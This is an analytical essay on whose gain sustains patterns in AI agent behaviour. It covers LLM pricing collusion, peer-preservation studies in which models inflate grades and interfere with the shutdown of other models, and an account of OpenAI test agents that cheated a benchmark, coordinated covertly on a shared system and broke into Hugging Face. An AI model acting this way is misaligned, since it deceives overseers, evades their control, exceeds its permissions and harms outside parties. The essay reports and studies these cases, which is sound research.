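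The firms clearly gain, and they may also be beneficiaries, because their profits could affect later prices through the record that each agent reads. An agent that sees good profits in the record could note that its current price is working and keep it. Fish and colleagues tested a related link, from an agent's notes to its prices. They rewound runs to an earlier period, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and compared the price it then set with the original one. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the mark-up that maximises the firms' joint profit. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount.

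The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone could not have raised prices in one case and lowered them in the other. So what the agents write affects what they charge. This effect is probably a small part of the explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned price wars.

Another trial counts against the idea that the agents carefully weigh future profits. Someone who cares less about later profits has more reason to undercut today. But when the researchers changed the second instruction to say that earlier profit is always preferable, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. The new instruction didn't say how much to prefer earlier profit, so a mild preference might not have justified undercutting. Still, if expected future profits were keeping prices high, one might expect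 the change to have some effect.

The gains also depended on how the researchers paired the agents. When one agent had the first instruction and its rival had the second, both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the second instruction charged less than its rival and earned more. Yet two agents with the first instruction earned more together than two with the second. The note-sharing agents in the Price equation example faced the same conflict. If each firm kept whichever instruction earned more than its direct rival's, the second instruction, which mentions undercutting, would tend to spread, but the first would survive if one supplier wrote the instructions for both firms and kept the pair with the highest total profit. The experiment included no such selection, so it cannot show which would happen.

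### Taking away the rival's price

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested language models in a more competitive market, where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Ordinary learning programs usually end up charging little more than cost there, but agents set up like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices well above cost.

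In a second set-up, prices fell quickly to near cost when two agents competed, the opposite of the first result. These agents decided only every 25 or 50 periods, read a summary of their own results, and gave a probability for each possible price instead of naming one. Both set-ups used the same broad class of language models, so neither the model nor the aim of making money was enough to produce high prices.

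To find out which difference mattered, the researchers returned to the market Fish and colleagues had used and changed one feature at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Prices fell most when the researchers hid the rival's price or replaced the full record with a summary. Each version had only five runs, and the runs varied a lot, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The agents also discussed the rival less, in 3 to 6 percent of their notes with summaries and hidden prices, compared with 96 to 99 percent with full records and visible prices.

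This is good evidence that the agents need to watch each other to keep prices high, which fits the usual account of tacit collusion. But watching a rival isn't always necessary. A simple program called UCB, which learns from its own profits and has no model of its opponent, also kept prices near the maximum when it played against a copy of itself. High prices alone therefore don't show that anyone has threatened or feared a price war.

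Hiding the rival's price changes what an agent knows without changing the payoff rule, so the test gives little evidence about whose profit sustains the pattern. One of the match-ups tests this more directly. A learning program called coin betting stayed just below the language model's high price and took 71 percent of the combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the language model gave up its high price, and both sellers' prices fell. We would expect this if the language model's own profit had been helping to keep its price up. But the coin-betting program also changed the prices that the language model saw, so the language model might have been reacting to those.

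Agents can also make money in ways that leave prices low. The agents that read summaries took 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit over 2,000 periods against four standard learning programs, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting with high prices. A firm might well adopt such an agent because it is profitable. The firm's gain would then help spread undercutting, which also benefits buyers, at least while the rivals are slow to learn. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and their results give another reason to be careful with it, since an agent's profits do not show whether its customers are paying too much.

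### Agents competing for a limited resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that share a resource with limited capacity, as electric cars share a few charging points. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If the number that try is within capacity, those agents each gain a point and the others each lose one. If too many try, the system overloads, and those that tried each lose a point while the others each gain one.

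The agents ran on language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to fit inside a device. Each model was given the number of agents that had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A program then turned this prediction into a probability that there would be room. "Followers" tended to try when their model predicted room, and "anti-followers" tended to do the opposite. In the more elaborate versions of the experiment, agents could shift towards the other disposition over time, and in the most elaborate version they also formed groups with similar agents.

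When there was room for only one agent, the most elaborate version overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet its followers won 84.2 percent of the time. Johnson concludes that some individuals do very well just when the system as a whole is failing.

That is true of their scores, but hardly any agent gains if we measure successful use of the resource. The system stayed within capacity in only 8.5 percent of rounds, and only in those rounds could an agent win by using the resource. At least about nine-tenths of the followers' wins must therefore have come from holding back while others caused an overload. If the agents were electric cars, most of the winners would have gone without a charge.

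The title's claim about intelligence also needs qualification, because the more capable populations in Johnson's experiment had a mixture of models and could adapt, but their models were not larger. For comparison, Johnson used seven agents that chose independently at random. When there was room for only one, each agent tried with probability 1/7, which gives a 26 percent chance that two or more tried in the same round. This is far better than 91.5 percent, but Johnson set the probability so that the average number of attempts matched capacity, which a designer who didn't know the capacity could not have done.

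The ranking reversed when there was room for four or more agents, and the elaborate populations overloaded least. Johnson also cites work by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models, including GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than the small ones in the same game. That result is more direct evidence on whether more capable models coordinate worse.

Changing the capacity changes the payoffs, and the pattern changed too. But capacity affects all seven agents, so we can't tell from the comparison whose gain matters. Johnson also wrote the rules by which agents adapted and formed groups, and acknowledges that agents left to themselves might not form such groups. The experiment shows what happens if agents adapt by those rules, but it is an assumption that real devices would adapt that way.

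### A convention with no particular beneficiary

In a 2025 study, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had populations of language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds and couldn't see what the whole population was doing. Even so, the population usually settled on a single name.

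Suppose the agents settle on J. They all gain from having some agreed name, and a model that wins points with J has a reason to choose J again, so feedback could plausibly run through the agents' own scores. But they would have scored just as well with Q, so an investigator would waste time looking for someone with an interest in J. The agents' gain may explain why they have a convention, but not why the convention is J.

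In the experiments, populations sometimes favoured one name over another even when individual agents, tested before they had any history, showed no such preference. A large enough committed minority that always used a different name could also get the rest to adopt it. Someone who wanted the population to use Q could therefore cause the change and gain from it. Even then, the new convention might continue after that person had lost interest, because any agent that went back to J on its own would fail to match its partners.

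A convention can persist in this way even when everyone would do better with another, as when the two agents with a shared utility got stuck at 0 and 0. At the software firm, the agents might keep a long label for urgent patches because an agent that switched to a shorter one on its own would confuse the others.

In the naming game, an agent remembers both which names appeared and which succeeded, and language models often repeat what they have recently read. To separate the effect of success from that of repetition, an experimenter could keep the same pairings but give no points for a match. If the population still settled on one name, the convention would not depend on the agents' scores, and repetition might be enough to produce it.

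### When the experimenter names the beneficiary

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated agents that try to keep options open, either their own or another agent's. Their measure is empowerment, which is how far an agent's actions can influence its own later state. In symbols,

*E* = max *I*(*Y*; *U*).

Here *U* is a sequence of actions, *Y* is what the agent later senses of its own state, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one learns about *U* by seeing *Y*. The maximum is over the ways the agent might choose its actions. An agent that ends up facing the same way whatever it does has no empowerment over its direction.

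The researchers applied this to a flock of simulated agents that move at a constant speed and tend to turn in the direction their neighbours are moving. If the agents do nothing else, they soon all move in one direction, and their average empowerment falls because the neighbours increasingly determine where each agent goes. When each of 125 agents acted to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed higher.

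In another simulation, Shah and colleagues designated one of 100 agents as the leader. All 100 acted to increase the leader's empowerment, and it did increase. The other 99 lined up with one another while the leader moved against them, so they gave up much of their own freedom to choose their direction.

We know that the leader is the beneficiary in this flock only because the researchers wrote that into the program. From the agents' movements alone, an observer might take the leader for a straggler and suppose that the others lined up for the good of the group. Nor does lining up show that anyone's gain helps to maintain the pattern, since ordinary flocks line up simply because of the turning rule.

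In Elster's terms, an anticipated effect, rather than an actual one, explains the behavior of the 99. At each step they choose the turn they calculate will increase the leader's empowerment, without waiting to see whether it does.

The same study varies the intended beneficiary in a system of two motorised pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. Each pendulum has most influence over its own angle when it stands upright. If both act for their own empowerment and one is much stronger, the stronger one usually reaches the top and holds the weaker one down. The researchers then made the right pendulum act for the left one's empowerment. The left pendulum got upright across a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not when each acted for itself. The motors and the tendon were unchanged, so the difference must come from whose empowerment the right pendulum acted to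 increase.

### Models that protect other models

In the spring of 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, including Yujin Potter and Dawn Song, reported that language models sometimes protect other models from shutdown. Their paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, covers eight models. In a typical scenario, a fictional company asks one model to grade a second model's work and will shut the second model down if the grade is too low. The work is poor, so an honest grade leads to shutdown. The first model is told how well the two have worked together in the past, but nobody asks it to protect the second.

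All eight models protected the other model in some runs, for example by inflating its grade or interfering with the shutdown. In the most extreme conditions, they did so up to 99 percent of the time. They protected both cooperative and uncooperative peers, but cooperative ones more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse the task (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*).

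If we measure gain by time in use, the protected model gains in these scenarios, and the company loses because it gets false grades and keeps a poor model running. But the protected model's survival doesn't make the grading model act the same way again, because the researchers start the next run with the same unchanged model. So the protected model gains, but nothing in the experiment makes it the beneficiary in a functional explanation. The word "loyalty" suggests a relationship in which each party has something to lose, and although the scenario describes such a relationship, none exists in the experiment.

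In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai offers a simpler explanation. The models learned from human writing, and people tend to protect one another, so what looks like loyalty might be imitation of human behaviour. Other critics suspect that the models recognised the scenarios as artificial. Potter replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and was never meant to attribute a motive. Song told Kahn that her team does not know the cause. The paper's possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models.

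An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, narrows the list a little. It tested five of the original models and found the same general pattern, though the rates sometimes differed considerably, especially for Gemini 3 Flash. In a further test, it replaced the second model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human and the AI colleague received about the same protection.

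This makes a special loyalty among AI systems unlikely as the main cause. It fits Dickerson's suggestion, since people often go easy on a colleague whose job is at risk, but it also fits an overly broad reluctance to cause harm. Imitation of how people treat colleagues seems to better explain why past cooperation has an effect, and the reluctance seems to better explain why uncooperative peers are protected too. Both could contribute. False grades are a problem in either case for an operator who relies on one model to check another, but the remedy may depend on the cause. Hiding the history between the two models would help only to the extent that this history affects the grades.

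### Payoffs and earlier training

The fixed-fee trial at the software firm would change one party's gain, leave the others' alone, and show whether the pattern changes too. The pricing experiments don't quite allow this, because a firm's profit and its agent's score are the same number. An experimenter could separate them by taxing the extra profit from high prices while showing the agent its profit before tax. The agent would then have no reason to change its prices. The experimenter could also add a manager, human or simulated, who sees the profit after tax and can rewrite the agent's instructions. If the manager left high prices alone when they were profitable but ended them when the tax took away the extra profit, the firm's gain would be part of what sustained the high prices.

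None of the pricing experiments had anyone in that position. The researchers wrote the instructions, ran the agents for a fixed number of periods and compared the results. They could learn how agents respond to what they read, but not which agents or instructions a firm would keep after a bad year. We would need evidence from actual markets to learn whether firms keep such software because it raises prices.

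The models in these experiments are also already trained and may bring habits with them, like the coding model that wrote clear comments before it joined a team. Fish and colleagues leave open what in training makes language models wary of price wars. They suggest that models might learn to price collusively from public documents about collusion, such as court cases and academic papers, including their own. More cases would then produce more documents for later models to learn from. This process would be more like the leaking gas hose than a cartel. Sellers would gain from the resulting prices, but collusive pricing would be passed on to later models because it harms buyers, which is what leads to the cases.

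Earlier training can also mislead an otherwise careful experimenter. Suppose researchers rewarded a model for accurate grades, and it kept inflating the grades of peers that faced shutdown. They could conclude that its present score does not sustain the habit. But the company that trained the model might earlier have rewarded a general reluctance to do harm, because customers preferred models that had it. The company's gain would then help explain the habit, and the peers' survival would be a side effect.

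Researchers can investigate this more directly when they have copies of a model from several stages of its training. The replication of the peer-protection study used OLMo-3-7B, a small model with publicly available intermediate versions. At three successive stages, the rates of the four kinds of protective misbehaviour added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percent. The model tried to copy the other model to safety less often and pretended to comply when observed more often, but the later training apparently neither created nor removed the overall tendency. The researchers could not test the version before these three because it could not operate the tools in the scenarios. The earliest version they tested had already been trained on sample answers, so the tendency might have come from those answers or from the general text the model was trained on first.

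## Observation of pricing software and public agent platforms

Economists who study pricing software in real markets can't change anyone's payoff and usually can't inspect the software. They can still measure who gains and by how much, sometimes to a fraction of a cent. Learning whose gain keeps the software in use is much harder, because that depends on decisions to renew or cancel, which companies rarely announce. Researchers who study public websites for AI agents have the same difficulty and also have to work out which posts an agent wrote without a person's help.

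### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office as it happens. Apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers, but rival stations can read them too. Software that learns how to set fuel prices became widely available in 2017. Harrington (2024) reports that a program from one supplier, a2i Systems, came into wide use in Germany.

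No public record shows which stations bought such software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures shifted sharply within four weeks: how many times a day its price changed, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. About 30 percent of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in the middle of 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, summarise a later version in an article with the same main title. The later version uses four measures, including responses to oil prices and local weather, and finds that about 20 percent of stations adopted.

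Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and an ambitious manager might both buy it and raise the station's margin, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price. To get around this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of support from headquarters, which should have little to do with any one station's manager. But if a brand bought software and told its stations to stop discounting in the same month, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of that instruction. It helps that a second method, based on the quality of local broadband, gave broadly similar and somewhat larger estimates.

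Margins rose after adoption by about 9 percent in the early version of the study and about 15 percent in the later one, but the effect differed greatly between markets. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In markets with two stations, the average margin stayed the same if only one adopted, but if both did, it rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 percent, and drivers paid about 4 cents a litre more. The published version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), adds that margins in markets with three stations also rose only where all three had adopted.

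If the software only helped stations predict demand or wholesale costs, a station without competitors should have gained as well. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which suggests that the software took time to learn how to do this. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, though no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the tacit collusion in laboratory experiments, but Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

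### Why the stations keep the software

Where both stations adopted the pricing software, both gained and drivers paid about 2 euros more to fill a 50-litre tank. A few drivers elsewhere paid less, because adopting stations with no competitor lowered their highest prices. The vendor gains from every station that pays for its software, whatever happens to margins.

A station's profit could plausibly sustain its high prices even if nobody at the station noticed the connection. Vendors describe programs that record the sales each price produced and use the results to choose later prices. They also report that most customers let the programs run without human intervention.

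It is less clear why the stations keep paying for the software. Higher margins across the market can't have been the reason while only one of two stations had it, or in the first year after both did. The adopter may have gained at its rival's expense, which a market average would hide, or sold more fuel at the same margin. It may also have saved the time it had spent setting prices by hand, or expected profits later. Any of these would be a reason to keep the software, but only the last is related to the weaker competition that followed.

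The seller isn't always a single party, either. Brands own some German stations, while independent owners run others under licence, and the data do not distinguish between the two. If headquarters pays for the software and decides whether to renew it, the owner of a licensed station could earn more per litre without having any say in whether the software is kept.

### Rental software in the United States

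RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords every day. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had better information about adoption than the German researchers. They used old industry surveys, press releases and social media to establish which property managers had bought pricing software between 2005 and 2019. By the end of that period, all twenty of the largest managers had. Two products of similar size, RealPage's YieldStar and its main competitor's LRO, dominated the market until RealPage bought the competitor in December 2017.

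Such software can raise landlords' profits by helping each landlord respond faster to changes in the market, or by recommending the rents that would earn the most for all its users together. Suppose a rent increase leads a tenant to move to a flat across the street. The first landlord loses a tenant, but if the building across the street uses the same software, the two landlords together lose nothing. A program that maximises their combined profit will therefore recommend a higher rent than one that helps each landlord separately.

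Calder-Wang and Kim found good evidence of faster responses. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less than comparable buildings and had fewer empty flats, whereas coordination would have kept their rents up. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty flats, which fits either faster responses or coordination.

To test for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They then calculated the markup of rent over cost under two models, one in which each landlord maximised its own profit and one in which all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. The joint-profit model fitted better for users of YieldStar and for users of LRO before the merger. They found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. The markups in the two models differed by an average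 of $25 a month per flat. With about 4.2 million flats using the software, they put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying their two figures gives nearer $1.3 billion.

This resembles testing whether a group behaves like one agent, and it has a similar limitation. Rents looked as they would if the users were maximising joint profit, but Calder-Wang and Kim could not see the algorithm and don't claim to know how the coordination arose. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), points out that pooling information can change rents even when nobody colludes, and proposes a way to separate this effect from collusion. A PYMNTS article offers a reason why the $25 is fairly small. When most flats are already full, a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a neighbouring landlord, so landlords have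 less to gain from coordinating.

### The lawsuits over rents

In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that it helped landlords avoid competition. RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit" (Fortune, 2024). In November 2025 the two sides announced a settlement under which RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A North Carolina judge approved it in 2026. The judgment restricts the use of confidential data to set rents, according to WSOC-TV. RealPage can keep selling the software, and the law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on mostly as usual.

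Several states had joined the same case, and their claims continue. By 1 October 2026 the court had refused to dismiss them, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reports. The District of Columbia is separately suing RealPage and several landlords. A judge has cancelled the jury trial planned for March 2027 in that case, according to *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* (Law360).

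Renters have sued as well. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords and property managers, all of which deny wrongdoing. *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* (IBTimes UK) reports that about $120 million of this will go to the renters' lawyers, and that the renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue. The order quoted in Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, dismisses the case only for the defendants that settled, although the headline could be read to mean that the whole case is over.

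None of these settlements establishes who gained from the software or by how much. The renters' shares will depend partly on estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, varying by market, but the court has not ruled on whether the landlords did anything wrong.

### Whose gain keeps the rental software in use

The Justice Department quotes a RealPage executive who saw "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing. "Everybody" here means the landlords. Describing the software as good for the rental market can make the same mistake of leaving out renters, who are also part of that market.

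Even for renters, the overall effect is uncertain. Those who signed a lease during the recession probably paid less because of the software, and many others later paid more. The $25 covers only the cost of coordination. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimates only that cost, not the software's overall effect on rents.

Landlords as a group gain from coordinated rents, but each has a reason to undercut the others, just like the sellers in the pricing experiments, so the group's gain doesn't explain why each landlord goes along. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the software's recommendations. They may do so because the software helps them fill flats in a bad year, and higher rents in good years may be a side effect. In that case each landlord's own gain would keep the software in use, and coordination would persist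 as a by-product, as lax reviewing did when the software firm copied its best coder.

Landlords who have never bought the software may gain too, if higher rents next door send tenants their way. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's attorney general, claims the opposite, that the software harms landlords who follow the rules. Any gain or loss to these landlords is a side effect, since they have no say in whether their neighbours renew the software.

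Property managers make the beneficiary harder to identify. Owners often let a management company set rents, and Calder-Wang and Kim recorded adoption by these companies. A manager paid a share of the rent gains when rents rise, but one paid a fixed fee might keep the software because it saves staff time, even if the owner would have earned just as much without it.

RealPage has the clearest interest in all its customers together. Engadget's *The DOJ files an antitrust suit against a software company* describes the government's allegation that a feedback loop strengthened the company's hold on the market. Such a loop might run through data, with each new customer supplying rent data that improves the recommendations and attracts the next customer. If RealPage then kept whichever pricing method brought in the most customers, its own gain would help sustain that method. To confirm this, investigators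 would need internal records of why the company changed the algorithm or left it alone.

The rental data can't settle the matter because they contain no cancellations. Once Calder-Wang and Kim had identified a company as an adopter, they assumed that it remained one. This is reasonable for estimating rents, but a study of beneficiaries would need data on which landlords stopped using the software, and whether those who had gained least were the most likely to stop.

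RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department may provide some of that evidence. If landlords benefited mainly from their competitors' confidential data, more of them should cancel now that the company faces limits on using it. If nearly all renew, the data probably mattered less than faster pricing or convenience. Neither result would be conclusive, because landlords might also cancel because they fear being sued, or renew because changing software is a nuisance.

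### Communities and norms on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, and votes contribute to a reputation score called karma. Humans can watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, which advertised more than 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts. If those figures are roughly right, over a million registered agents had never written a post.

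The largest claims about norms come from *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, and each community's agents came to follow their own norms, which they enforced even on agents from other communities. In other respects they were less like people on a discussion site. They showed little emotional give and take, rarely engaged in real dialogue, and often posted things that had little to do with their declared personas.

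*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests two readings of such results. Moltbook may be mostly a thin imitation of human behaviour online, or agents may have a social life that looks quite different from ours. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in most human social and economic systems.

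Thousands of agents write about the same subjects, including their tasks, the people they call "my human", and the novelty of being watched. Their apparent shared beliefs may come from common training, since many agents may run on the same few models, and those models learned from similar text. If the agents rarely hold a real conversation, common training seems a more likely explanation than persuasion.

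### How much of it did people direct?

Researchers disagree about how far Moltbook excludes humans. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a society with no human users in the loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says that the site limits direct human participation only "at the interface level". The second, more careful description seems right, because agents post through a programming interface and a person can tell an agent what to write before it posts.

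Researchers can't tell from the posts alone how much of the activity people directed. An agent might choose a subject by itself, follow a general instruction to be entertaining, or publish text its owner dictated, and the result could look the same on the site. Linking an account to its owner is optional, and the link would not show who chose the words. The mismatch between posts and declared personas might suggest that owners had little control, but only if the owners wrote the personas and still cared about them. Researchers would learn more from the agents' instructions and activity logs, which their owners hold.

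This uncertainty affects even the strongest result, the response to social rewards. Suppose an agent's joke about its owner receives many upvotes and it posts more jokes of the same kind. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent reads its own karma and repeats what worked. Its higher score is then part of the feedback path, as a station's profit is for petrol prices.
- The owner sees the upvotes, enjoys the attention, and tells the agent to write more jokes. The owner's gain then sustains them.
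- The site displays popular posts more prominently, so the agent reads more jokes and imitates them. The jokes could then persist even if neither the agent nor its owner gained anything.

In all three, upvotes come first and more jokes follow, so a record of posts and votes would look much the same.

### Who might gain from Moltbook's patterns

Account owners could become known through a popular agent's posts, because the homepage showed linked social media accounts and a "Top Pairings" leaderboard based on karma. But nine-tenths of the posts together received less than 4 percent of the upvotes, so very few owners can have gained much attention this way. Some may have kept their agents posting in the hope of a rare success, while others may have set up an agent once and forgotten about it.

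Moltbook gains from activity that people find interesting, and strange posts about life as an AI system probably attract more visitors than competent advice about spreadsheets. That gain can sustain the strange posts only if the people who run Moltbook respond to it, for instance by ranking such posts higher. A large audience gives them a reason to do so but doesn't show that they did.

Promoters might gain as well. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites Manik's finding that 18.4 percent of posts contained language encouraging action. An agent that follows such a post might install a tool and so benefit the tool's maker. But these posts could include harmless advice on organising files, and counting them does not show how many agents followed them. To identify promoters as beneficiaries, a researcher would have to show that successful recommendations led to more posts of the same kind,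 perhaps because a promoter started more agents after the first ones brought in customers.

The norms may also persist for reasons unrelated to anyone's benefit. A language model trained on many human forums may scold a newcomer for posting in the wrong place because people on forums do that. This may make the community tidier, but the scolding would continue even if tidiness benefited no one.

Researchers could check this without access to Moltbook's records. They could give fresh copies of the same models a submolt's name and description, but none of its posts, and ask them to write for it and respond to posts that don't belong there. If the copies produced the same norms and scolding, researchers would have little reason to look for a beneficiary among Moltbook's owners or promoters. If they didn't, something on the site must have helped to produce the norms, and researchers could next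 hide karma from some of the agents and see whether their behaviour changed. Only the platform could do that across the site, but someone who owns a few dozen agents could try it with those.

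## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: agents that risked their own scores

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Along the way, some of them took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but might produce information for the others. Outside investigators were later able to read these agents' private instructions and logs, a kind of access that researchers studying Moltbook didn't have.

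### What happened and what the investigators could see

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can attack a program through one specified flaw. Each agent had a separate task and was supposed to work alone. But some tasks were impossible by accident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified attack can't work on 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on a system they all used to install software.

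According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were runs of an unreleased research model, and the rest were runs of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

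Most of the attackers wanted to find out how ExploitGym was graded. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they had concluded from a paper about the test that a grader would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. They called such an agent "poisoned." But OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, and as far as METR could tell, the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

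Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, which included the reasoning each agent wrote before it acted. When they traced a random sample of 100 messages, nearly all came from agents whose transcripts they had. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it supplied about $400,000 in computing credits and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

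Other limits matter more for identifying a beneficiary. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the model. The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR warns that the summaries they wrote may present the original agents' reasoning too charitably or exaggerate how well those agents coordinated.

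### The experiments

METR calls the risky trials "self-risking experiments". In one kind, a failure would leave the agent without a working task. In another, an agent risked interfering with the grading of its own answer by arranging for information about the grading to reach the board after it had submitted. By then its run would be over, so it couldn't use anything the others learned. Several agents crashed or ended their runs in such experiments, but the report doesn't include the total number that took part.

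Much of this work went through an agent called PHASEONE[big], whose assignments had reached 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents, directly or through others. It told certain agents to recruit volunteers, and the recruiters looked for agents that had used up most of their budgets (the amount of work they could do before their runs ended). When one agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours, another told it that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result could save hundreds. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that it would keep its promise, though METR isn't certain that it did.

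A second recruit had a very large budget left. It expressed concern about giving up its chance to pass, then agreed, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Other agents took risks without being recruited. When an agent called 49903 suggested collecting information after submission, several agents near the end of their budgets quickly tried it. 49903 prepared a more ambitious version for itself but deleted it minutes before submitting, when it thought it had a good chance of passing. It had estimated that the attempt would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 percent.

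### Did the agents have anything to lose?

All the agents with impossible tasks could have gained from a general way to pass. That gave each a good reason to read the board, and perhaps to trade information on it, but not to run an experiment whose results would arrive after its own run had ended. The experimenter ends up worse off while the others benefit, as with the note-sharing agents in the Price equation example. Reciprocity might solve this problem, but METR found few explicit trades, and the others can't return a favor to an agent that has stopped running.

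A simpler explanation is that the volunteers thought they were giving up very little. A poisoned agent expected to be disqualified whatever it did, and an agent with almost no budget left had little chance of finding another solution. This probably explains much of the behaviour, because recruiters looked for such agents and used their poor prospects to persuade them.

But having little to lose only removes a reason to refuse. An agent with nothing at stake could also do nothing, or spend its last steps on an unlikely solution of its own. Something must still have inclined it to help, though even a slight inclination may be enough when it seems to have almost nothing to lose by helping. The explanation also doesn't cover every agent. Cotra has said in an interview that some agents helped the others even though they had solved their own tasks legitimately and did not fear disqualification.

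The volunteers were also wrong about how much they stood to lose. Because there was no check for improper answers, a poisoned agent that knew its answer could probably have passed by submitting it. If it ruined its task instead, it gave up much of the score it could have received. Its mistaken estimate can explain why it volunteered on that occasion, but whether training would reinforce volunteering depends on the score the agent actually received, not the score it expected.

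### Did the collective gain?

The agents on the board thought of themselves as a collective, and they did things that METR doubts a single agent of similar ability could have done even with much more time, such as learning part of how the test's grading ran. But if we measure the collective's gain by tasks passed, it may well have lost. Its members already had the answers they needed, their research was aimed at a check that didn't exist, and some wrecked their own tasks. METR did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions, so nobody can yet say how the total number of passes changed.

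There was still a feedback path within that week. PHASEONE[big] read reports of the first experiments and then assigned agents to find volunteers for more, so early successes helped to cause later attempts. The experiments may have continued because they were good for the collective. But PHASEONE[big] could equally have kept recruiting for its own benefit, since it was itself poisoned and was looking for a way to hide this from the grader it imagined. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that could help the others without helping PHASEONE[big], or the reverse.

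The path through the board also can't explain why the agents were so ready to cooperate. Agents had been using an earlier board in June. On 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the old messages. Two days later the agents in the new test were communicating again. Their readiness must have come from something that survived the erasure, such as the model's training, or from the situation, with many agents stuck on similar problems and sharing a system they could write to.

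Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different internal model, in a separate test, found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. The later agents benefited from the earlier agents' work, but the benefit came too late to explain why the earlier agents did it, and nothing suggests that it led anyone to run more agents like them.

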